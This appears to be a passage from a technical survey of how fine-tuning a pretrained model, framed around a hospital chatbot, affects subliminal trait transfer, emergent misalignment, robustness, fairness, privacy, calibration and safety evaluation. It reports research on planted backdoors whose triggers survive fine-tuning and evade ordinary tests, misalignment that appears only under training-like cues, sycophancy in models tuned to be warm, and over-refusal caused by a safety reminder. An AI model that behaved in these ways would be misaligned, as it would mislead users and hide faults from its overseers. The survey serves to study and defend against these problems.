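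The theorem covers one small step near the shared starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher trained for longer gives a clearer signal at first but may move too far for the student to keep following it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps in a small network that classifies digits and has extra outputs that are not trained to classify them. A student that learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise classifies real digits far better than chance, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher.

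In language models, a shared start is very helpful for subliminal learning but not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both, and compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
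|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is how much the probability of the favourite animal rose. The last column leaves out the unsuccessful runs, so transfer between different models was typically even weaker than that column shows.

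Researchers disagree about what in the teacher's output carries its trait to the student. It could be meaning, for example if a model that loves cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe argue against this because adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have obscured meaningful associations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends mostly on a few "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Hiding these from the student removes most of the effect. In Pythia, by contrast, Tang and colleagues kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer after replacing every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used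 each one. In OLMo, another family of open models, they kept 5% to 36%.

Results also differ on which training methods produce transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and none with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they combined the two methods in a model with 160 million weights, using a much higher learning rate.

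If the hospital trains its model on practice consultations written by a chat model, reading them for bad content won't rule out this kind of transfer. It would be safer to use a chat model from a different family than the model being trained, but Tang and colleagues cite two cases in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text.

### Inoculation and other remedies

Inoculation prompting reduces an unwanted trait by asking for it during training. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code, fine-tuned the model as usual, and left the sentence out afterwards. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

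They ran a simpler test of the idea on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English without it. They attribute this to the prompt making the trait unsurprising. When a model gives a training token the probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If the prompt raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training does little to change how the model behaves without the prompt. The innocent reason in Betley and colleagues' control may work the same way.

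In support of this, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws had no protective effect. In another test, the team taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching prompt for capitals, "You are Alice", worked less well. Prompts that mentioned malice also protected better than prompts that mentioned only evil, so choosing the wording still takes trial and error.

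Anthropic has used inoculation in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found, however, that this and other remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when a question resembles the training data. They asked the standard questions with and without such cues:

| Remedy | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With cues from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing insecure code with 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
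| Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards, GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Giving an innocent reason in each request, GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Mixing in harmless data mostly hid the problem, whereas later training removed nearly all of it. Inoculated models can respond to cues surprisingly unlike the prompt used in their training. Some models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest, though the same instruction had no such effect on the original model.

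The kind of training data matters here, as it did for forgetting. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was repeated later, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had an effect after training on the other model's answers, but not after training on GPT-4.1's own.

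Wang and colleagues took 35 steps to repair a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. Training on secure code reduced misalignment on their questions to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The questions did not include cues from the original training data, and the finding about response length in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to check such fast recoveries. Gulati and Raval had less success with the image model. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered its score from 70.7 to 40.8, and steering against the misaligned direction lowered it to 50.4.

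Intervening inside the model can also make misalignment worse. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the bad character during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering, but they ran each condition only once.

### Which trait will spread

A single misalignment rate gives little idea of what a model will do wrong. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours measured differed by more than 0.20 on the Δ scale. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the standard questions but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Those fine-tuned on one set of wrong maths answers also averaged zero, but with a shift of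 0.31 in deception.

Internal features provide some clues. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtle errors, and they gave more absurd answers. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users more bad advice. The team found these patterns by comparing finished models, and steering with a single feature did not reproduce any model's mix of bad behaviours.

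Misalignment on a given question can also fall as the share of bad data grows. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, the average misalignment rate under the coding cue rose steadily, but the rate for the question about a single wish peaked and then fell. They trained six models at each of three key mixtures, and the difference was too large to be chance.

Subliminal transfer is no easier to forecast, and it varies widely depending on which animal the teacher prefers. Tang and colleagues also taught teachers a preference through written documents. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias. Testing a teacher's own behaviour is therefore not enough to predict what its students will learn.

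The hospital's past consultations probably contain some outdated or mistaken advice. Wang and colleagues' tests with mixtures of correct and incorrect answers suggest that a few errors wouldn't produce visible misalignment, but the researchers used deliberately wrong answers and tested only a few proportions. A medical exam would not reveal the kind of change they found. To detect it, the hospital would also have to ask its adapted model about money, politics and other people, and phrase some of those questions like its consultations, since any misalignment is most likely to appear there.

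## Robustness, fairness, privacy, calibration and accuracy after adaptation

The hospital's adapted model could still refuse everything it refused before, show no sign of misalignment, and yet fail patients in more ordinary ways. It might change a diagnosis because the patient phrased something oddly, judge men and women differently, reveal a former patient's details, or sound certain when it is guessing. The hospital needs to know where each fault comes from, because choosing another starting model would fix those that came with the original, while changing the training would fix those that adaptation introduced.

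### Robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs that someone has altered, within a small limit, to make it fail. For an image x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

L is the model's loss. At ε = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one level out of 256, which is too small for anyone to notice.

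Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, attacked models at this strength during fine-tuning. They started from an image model pretrained on 14 million pictures and fine-tuned it on six datasets with seven methods, ranging from training only a new output layer to training every weight. On Caltech256, a dataset of objects in 256 classes, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The trade-off was mild on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes the model had already learned in pretraining, and severe on a dataset of 200 bird species.

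Their explanation is that the model first uses robust features and later picks up fragile ones, which help to predict the label but which a tiny change can reverse. They support this with a calculation in which the pretrained model gives d weak features a weight of 1/d each, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They conclude that each feature needs a strength of at least 2.33/√(d + k) for the model to reach 99% accuracy, so training more weights lets the model rely on weaker features. The explanation may be right, but the calculation doesn't support it, because it counts the k features as new when they are already among the d. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, it doubles each one, which can't change whether the total is above or below zero, so the required strength stays at 2.33/√d.

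The choice of adaptation method mattered, but no method was best on every dataset. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against robustness for the best checkpoints of each run and measured the area under the curve. BitFit, which trains only the constant terms in each layer, did best on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21 compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, did best on the bird dataset, with 0.15 compared with 0.09. The abstract gives Compacter's lead over the average on Caltech256 as 57.5%, but the paper's table shows that this is its lead on the dog breed dataset and that its lead on Caltech256 is 24%.

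Robustness to new kinds of picture followed a different pattern. When models were trained on one style, such as clip art, and tested on others, such as photographs, accuracy on the new styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning did best, peaking at 73% on average, and training only the output layer did worst, at 61%. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite in their work on feature distortion. Whether freezing the network helps or hurts depends on how well its features already suit the new task, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

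*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary image models with ones trained to withstand attacks. The robust models were less accurate on their original task but equally good or better on 12 new ones. With only a new output layer, they reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% for ordinary models. Training all the weights narrowed the gap to 98.7% against 97.7%. These results show that robust pretraining produces useful features, but the accuracies were measured on unaltered images, so they don't show whether the adapted model can still withstand an attack.

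Wu and He cite a proof that robustness carries over to the adapted model when the pretrained features are robust and adaptation changes only a new linear layer. Suppose no permitted alteration of an image moves its features by more than κ. The new layer multiplies the features by weights w, so its score moves by at most ‖w‖κ, and the alteration can't change any prediction whose score is further than that from the decision boundary. If training also changes the features, the old κ is no longer guaranteed to hold.

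Most public models aren't robust, so a developer who wants robustness has to add it during fine-tuning, by training on attacked images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects accuracy in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. At an attack strength of 4/255, accuracy on unaltered images dropped by at least 10% in every case they tested, and some models learned almost nothing. The attacks delayed learning. On pictures of aircraft, accuracy stayed below 5% for more than 30 passes through the data.

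Their remedy is to start with ordinary fine-tuning and strengthen the attacks gradually. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under attack, for two of their six models.

| Model and task | Constant attack strength | Gradual increase |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, aircraft | 6.4%, 2.8% | 58.6%, 13.2% |
| Swin, cars | 60.2%, 29.7% | 84.7%, 43.2% |
| Swin, birds | 72.3%, 41.9% | 82.3%, 41.6% |
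| ViT, dogs | 56.4%, 20.0% | 70.7%, 15.7% |

At this strength, the gradual schedule raised ordinary accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task. It lowered accuracy under attack in nine of them, usually by a few points.

For a hospital chatbot, robustness mostly means coping with patients who ramble, use slang and contradict themselves. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* tested Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned version of it on clean cases and on altered versions of them. When the patient's account contradicted the laboratory results, for example because the patient denied drinking, Qwen3-8B changed 27% of the judgments it had got right on the clean cases, and the fine-tuned model changed 50%. Rewording cases in everyday language changed 21% of Qwen3-8B's correct judgments of urgency and 29% of the fine-tuned model's.

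According to the paper, the fine-tuned model did worse on every safety measure, but the paper's figures contain one exception. For emotional messages, the score for picking out relevant facts rose from 0.054 to 0.27, though both values are very poor. The same score fell from 1.17 to 0.64 when irrelevant details were added, and from 0.63 to 0.55 when events were out of order. These scores are only useful for comparison, because the printed formula can't exceed about 3.3, yet GPT-5's reported score is 4.98. The samples are also small. The increase from 27% to 50% compares 9 of 33 judgments with 14 of 28, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

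### Fairness

A theory of fairness transfer can borrow the form of the classical error bound. Let Δ(f) measure the unfairness of a model f, for instance the difference between two groups in how often they get a positive result. In Wu and He's survey, fairness transfers from source S to target T if

Δ_T(f) ≤ Δ_S(f) + δ

where δ depends on how much the two domains differ. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive a version in which δ = L·B. B lists the largest possible shift for each group, and L lists how fast unfairness can grow as that group shifts.

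Suppose a triage model marks 30% of men and 28% of women as urgent, a gap of 0.02. At a new hospital, the men differ from the original ones by at most 0.1 on the chosen scale and the women by at most 0.2, and the gap can grow by 0.5 per unit of shift. The new gap is then at most

0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.17

The theorem covers a fixed model applied to new people, but for this measure of unfairness it is easy to extend to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the decision for a share c₀ of one group and c₁ of the other, the gap can grow by at most a further c₀ + c₁. Changing 10% of the decisions in each group would raise the limit in the example from 0.17 to 0.37. This is a worst case, in which every change widens the gap, but it shows that fairness in the starting model guarantees little about fairness after fine-tuning.

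Researchers disagree about whether bias passes from pretraining into adapted models. The evidence against this comes mainly from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), in which RoBERTa was fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies. The fine-tuned model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography was a man's. Removing gender associations from the pretrained model made almost no difference, and neither did replacing the pretrained weights with random ones. With random weights, the pattern of bias across occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The biographies predicted the bias much better. Where the share of women in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's was 6.5% higher. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also attributes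 most of the variation in bias to the fine-tuning data.

Balancing the hospital's data might do little to reduce bias. Steed and colleagues trained on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. Equal numbers don't change how people write about male and female surgeons. In a second experiment, on detecting abusive comments, pretraining mattered somewhat more, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

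The evidence that bias carries over from a pretrained model to its adapted version is strongest when adaptation changes the model least. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked four language models which of two workers a pronoun referred to, as in a sentence about a nurse and a surgeon. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model picked it for "he" than for "she", first using the model's raw word probabilities and again after adapting the model with a prompt. The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model. For other traits, tested with different questions, the lower bound ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for social and economic status.

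Bias can shrink even when the correlation is high. If biases of 40, 20 and −20 points halve to 20, 10 and −10, the correlation is still 1. Something like this happened in Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt. The paper gives identical figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after prompting, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error. It is unsurprising that the same occupations stayed on the same side, since prompting doesn't change the weights.

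Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that bias from pretraining can persist after fine-tuning. They pretrained an image model to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. Then they fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women. The model still tended to call men old, whether fine-tuning changed all the weights or just the output layer. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data didn't fully remove the bias when only the output layer was trained.

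These results are compatible. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples that contained the bias, so the model could learn it with or without pretraining. In the experiment with women's faces, the new data contained no information about men, so nothing in training removed the old association. The hospital should therefore expect its consultations to largely determine how the model answers similar questions, and the starting model's biases to persist on other questions, which would include those about rare diseases and small minorities.

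*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studied instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It compared base models with their tuned versions on prompts that mentioned the user's occupation and background. Tuning raised the expertise of the answers overall but mostly preserved the ranking of demographic groups by how expert their answers were. It also widened the differences in the answers' reading level between users of different ages and levels of education, which may be helpful or patronising depending on the user.

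The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning seems to matter less. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for differences between groups in four image and language models. It found that LoRA sometimes made bias worse, but with no consistent pattern, and that LoRA was often as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer.

After medical tuning, the Qwen model made biased judgments on 13 of 40 pairs of cases, up from 6. The paper calls the result statistically significant, but its test compares the tuned model with DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, which had 4 biased pairs each, not with the Qwen model before tuning. The paper suggests that medical texts concentrate the biases of medicine, which is plausible, but nobody has checked the training texts for this.

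### Privacy

An adapted model can leak both the developer's data and the hospital's. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who receives a pretrained model can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the developer's training data. This is called membership inference, and it can be harmful even if the record itself stays hidden. For example, if everyone in the training data had a certain disease, learning that a neighbour was among them reveals that the neighbour had it too.

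Fine-tuning a language model on private records, such as a hospital's consultations, can expose personal details. A model can reduce its loss on most text by learning general patterns, but it can predict a patient's telephone number only by memorising it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning increased the rate at which outsiders could extract personal details. Attacks that push a model out of its usual style of answering have increased leakage by orders of magnitude, even in models with safety training, which was once thought to prevent such leaks.

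Repetition in the fine-tuning data is a large part of the privacy risk. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) varied how often a sensitive item appeared in that data and found that extraction rose sharply with the number of copies. The number at which this rise began differed so much between models, and even between training runs, that the study found no safe number of copies. Medical records can contain this kind of repetition, since a patient with a chronic illness may appear in dozens of consultations and the hospital's address in all of them.

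The method of fine-tuning also affects how much a model memorises. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. By a measure that looks for copied or closely paraphrased text, models trained with LoRA memorised almost nothing while still doing the task well. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation grows with LoRA's rank and then levels off. But memorisation does not seem to depend only on how many weights can change, because earlier experiments found the most memorisation when researchers trained only the output layer. Those experiments used other measures, including membership inference, which may show that a record was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it.

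Differential privacy is the main method that comes with a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method A is ε-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

When ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record, so the model can't reveal much about that record. (This ε is unrelated to the ε that measures the strength of an attack on an image.) In practice, training limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to each step.

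Che (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out exactly what this guarantee buys. Take any score between 0 and 1 for how well a model knows a record, and compare its average with and without the record in training. The difference is at most tanh(ε/2). For ε = 0.1 that is 0.05, and for ε = 8 it is 0.9993, which is no protection at all. Extracting a secret is a separate matter. Suppose that nobody could guess the secret in one try with probability above 2^−H. Without the record, an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m × 2^−H, and differential privacy multiplies this by at most e^ε. To keep the risk below τ, it is therefore enough that

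H ≥ ε log₂e + log₂(m/τ)

With ε = 8, 100 guesses and a tolerated risk of 1%, the right side is 11.5 + 13.3 = 24.8 bits. A random nine-digit patient number has 29.9 bits, so it is safe even though the guarantee allows the model to memorise it almost completely. A date of birth within the last century is not safe, because it has only about 15 bits. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so it is weaker for a patient with many consultations, although Che shows that it weakens more slowly than the usual formula suggests.

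Researchers disagree about how much private training reduces performance. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* describes substantial losses as common. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private training of a Llama model with 1 billion weights reduced leaks of personal data more than any other method tested, with minimal loss of task performance. A form of preference training worked markedly better on a larger Llama model than on the small one, and kept performance close to the best. No method removed the leaks entirely. A simpler method, which leaves random tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a whole passage, reduces verbatim copying but offers no guarantee. The simplest precaution is still to delete names, numbers and duplicates before training.

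### Calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Say the hospital's model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is

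0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

A low calibration error can be misleading. This model got 72% of its answers right, so if it had claimed 72% confidence every time, its error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average can also hide unfairness. If the model is overconfident about women and underconfident about men, the two errors can cancel within a bin. Ding and colleagues therefore compared calibration group by group, and found no consistent harm from LoRA there either.

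Pretraining encourages good calibration, and preference training can spoil it. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives A the probability p has an expected pretraining loss of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the honest value. If training instead rewards right answers, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The model learns to give A every time, and its probabilities no longer reflect its doubts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. On a set of exam questions, the calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The hospital can't assume that the chat model it downloads has kept the calibration of its base model, and its own fine-tuning may change it again.

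### Accuracy, new facts and a warmer tone

Fine-tuning can also make a model produce more false statements. Hospitals often want to teach a model new facts, such as this year's guidelines. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two groups. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had been able to answer before. One reading is that fine-tuning on new facts trains a model to make claims that its earlier training doesn't support. Stopping early avoided most of the damage because the model had learned few of the new facts by then. For guidelines that change every year, hospitals would do better to put the text in the prompt.

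Training a model to change its tone can also make it less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, fine-tuned five models on friendlier versions of ordinary answers. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability held up, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. A hospital is the kind of customer that would ask for a warmer model, and many of its users are frightened or unhappy.

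The medical stress tests may show some of the same effect. GPT-5 gave up 27% of its correct judgments when a patient contradicted the evidence, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. The paper attributes this to training that rewards agreeableness, but that is a guess, because the team had no version of GPT-5 without such training for comparison.

### Hidden flaws and planted behaviours

Some inherited faults appear only on particular inputs. Salman, Jain and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why these faults survive fine-tuning. As in the example of feature distortion, training never changes the weight of a feature that is zero in every training input. If the pretrained classifier relies on a mark that appears in none of the fine-tuning images, it will still rely on that mark afterward.

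To test this in real networks, they planted an association between a small coloured mark and pictures of dogs in the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on other datasets, none of which contained the mark, adding it to a test image still caused mistakes. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning updated all the weights. Surprisingly, the number of marked images in pretraining did not clearly affect how much of the effect remained. Spreading the mark evenly over the new training data removed the effect under full fine-tuning, but not when only the output layer was updated.

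Such flaws can also arise by accident. Image models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. When the same team fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, a yellow circle still skewed its answers, but the circle did not affect a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

Wu and He review attacks in which someone tampers with a model before others adapt it. The adapted model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken the planted behaviour, but attackers have found ways to make it last. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't contain the trigger. Some defences look for inputs whose answers change abruptly when a few words are hidden, since a triggered answer depends on very little of the text. The hospital's best protection is to get its starting model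 from a source it has reason to trust. If it knows of a specific flaw, it can add counterexamples to its training data and update all the weights, though this may weaken the model's refusals.

### Whether the properties move together

The hospital cannot test one of these properties and infer the others, because they do not always rise and fall together. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, accuracy and adversarial robustness rose together for only about 400 steps. After that they stopped rising together, while accuracy on new styles of picture continued to track ordinary accuracy. A comparison of the models at step 300 would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from one at step 3,000.

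A trade-off between two properties is not necessarily fixed. Ngnawé and colleagues improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack in 21 of their 30 combinations by changing only the schedule of the attacks. Much of the loss that had seemed to come from making models robust was due to poor training.

The medically tuned Qwen model is the clearest case of properties falling together. Its fairness score dropped from 0.850 to 0.675, the share of judgments it kept under pressure from 0.758 to 0.603, and its average score for picking out facts from 0.62 to 0.49, each a loss of about a fifth. General damage to the model could produce this pattern, but so could a narrower change that affects all three, such as paying more attention to irrelevant details, and results from one model can't show which explanation is right.

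A compressed Qwen model in the same study shows the opposite. It stores each weight in only 4 bits, and it picked out facts very poorly once the team added irrelevant details. Yet it judged the urgency of 39 out of 40 clean cases correctly, and only one of those 39 judgments changed when the patient used everyday language. The other 38 stayed correct, so the model had kept this ability despite losing the other, although the paper treats the stability as an illusion produced by a system too damaged to react. Testing either ability alone would not have revealed how the model performed on the other.

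## Evaluating adapted models

Repeating the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning would have caught the clinical model's loss of refusals. But the hospital would often get a different result if it used another test, repeated the fine-tuning or graded the answers with another program.

### One hundred models

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, April 2026) checks whether safety results for a starting model still hold after adaptation. It covers 100 models. Some are widely used medical and legal models, and others are controlled adaptations of open foundation models, which the team compared with their starting models. People rely on the public models, but these differ from one another in data, training method and starting model all at once, so it is harder to tell what caused a change than with the controlled adaptations.

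The team used both general safety tests and field-specific tests. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in the scores, in both directions. Models frequently improved on some tests while getting worse on others, so many of them could not be described as simply safer or less safe than before.

Tests would show some disagreement even if fine-tuning changed nothing. If a hospital runs four tests and each score moves up or down by chance alone, all four move the same way only one time in eight. Small contradictory changes are therefore weak evidence of anything. Large ones, like those Khan and colleagues report, are harder to explain by chance and suggest that the tests measure different things.

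### Medical models and their starting models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tests whether medical fine-tuning makes models safer in general. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room by choosing among 11 skills, such as picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

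Seven of 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.451). Medical fine-tuning could still affect individual models, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. If seven models each improved by 20 points and seven each worsened by 20, the average change would be zero. Model size may matter as well as the fine-tuning recipe, because the 4-billion-weight MedGemma model was less safe than its counterpart and the 27-billion-weight one was safer.

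The starting models also had limited room to get worse. All 17 Llama-based models in the test violated the principles on more than 60% of the instructions, and their average was 80.7%. With safer starting models, the results of the comparison might have been less even.

The same models also received 270 harmless versions of the instructions, to check whether low violation rates came from refusing everything. This check matters most for quick fixes, such as adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompt. The reminder lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. In the small MedGemma model, it raised refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, while the model still violated the principles on at least 71.9% of the harmful ones. A hospital that measured only violations would have missed the rise in refusals and might have judged the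 reminder a success.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) measures medical ability and patient safety separately. For medical ability, it uses HealthBench, where GPT-4 grades a model's reply at the end of a health conversation against criteria that physicians wrote. For patient safety, it uses a different benchmark with a language model as judge, and clinicians review the results. The hospital has clinicians on its staff, so it could do the same.

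### One model, two verdicts

Two sound tests can disagree about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a fine-tuned model answers 5% of requests for help with a crime, down from 10%, but gives reckless advice in response to 40% of risky questions about health or money, up from 30%. Test A contains 80 requests about crime and 20 about advice, while test B contains 20 about crime and 80 about advice. The rate of harmful responses falls from 14% to 12% on test A but rises from 26% to 33% on test B.

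| | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 8 + 6 = 14 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Safer |
| Test B | 2 + 24 = 26 | 1 + 32 = 33 | Less safe |

If w is the share of requests about crime, the rate changes by −5w + 10(1 − w) points. This change goes from positive to negative at w = 2/3, which reverses the verdict. The hospital would have to choose w based on what its patients are likely to ask and how bad each kind of failure would be, because nothing about the model determines the right value.

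In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council tested models for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They combined 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to mark the answers. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than before on one collection, SORRY-Bench, but more on another, which the team had filtered to keep only requests with clearly harmful intent.

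Two judges can also score the same answers differently. Llama Guard marks whether an answer is harmful, whereas the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench marks whether the model did what the user asked. An answer that explains the dangers of a drug without helping anyone misuse it may count as harmless under Llama Guard but as compliance under the SORRY-Bench judge. In models trained on Alpaca, compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates. In the smallest one, Llama-3.2-1B, compliance mostly rose between the first and fifth pass through the data while harm fell.

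The compliance rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a tool to rate the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity. In a Llama model, compliance rose too, but the average toxicity changed much less, and some of the answers counted as compliant were essentially harmless.

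### Random seeds and temperature

A single training run can't show how much results vary between runs. Fraser and colleagues, also at the National Research Council, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. These and some extra runs produced 150 adapted models. The researchers tested these models on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

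Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect was clear, but its size varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the model complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 between models that a developer would describe identically.

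A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. If two fine-tuning methods each varied that much, then with one run of each, their results would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With five runs of each, about 5 points would be enough. Many papers on protecting refusals report one run per method, so their smaller improvements may be due to chance.

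Temperature is another source of variation. It controls how random the choice of each word is. If a model gives a word the probability p, its chance of writing that word at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T), and at T = 0 it always writes the most likely word. A model might start a refusal with probability 0.6 and a harmful answer with probability 0.4. At temperature 0 it always refuses, so a test at that setting gives it a perfect score on this request. It gives the harmful answer 36% of the time at 0.7 and 40% of the time at 1. If three patients make the same request at 0.7, the chance that at least one gets the harmful answer is 74%.

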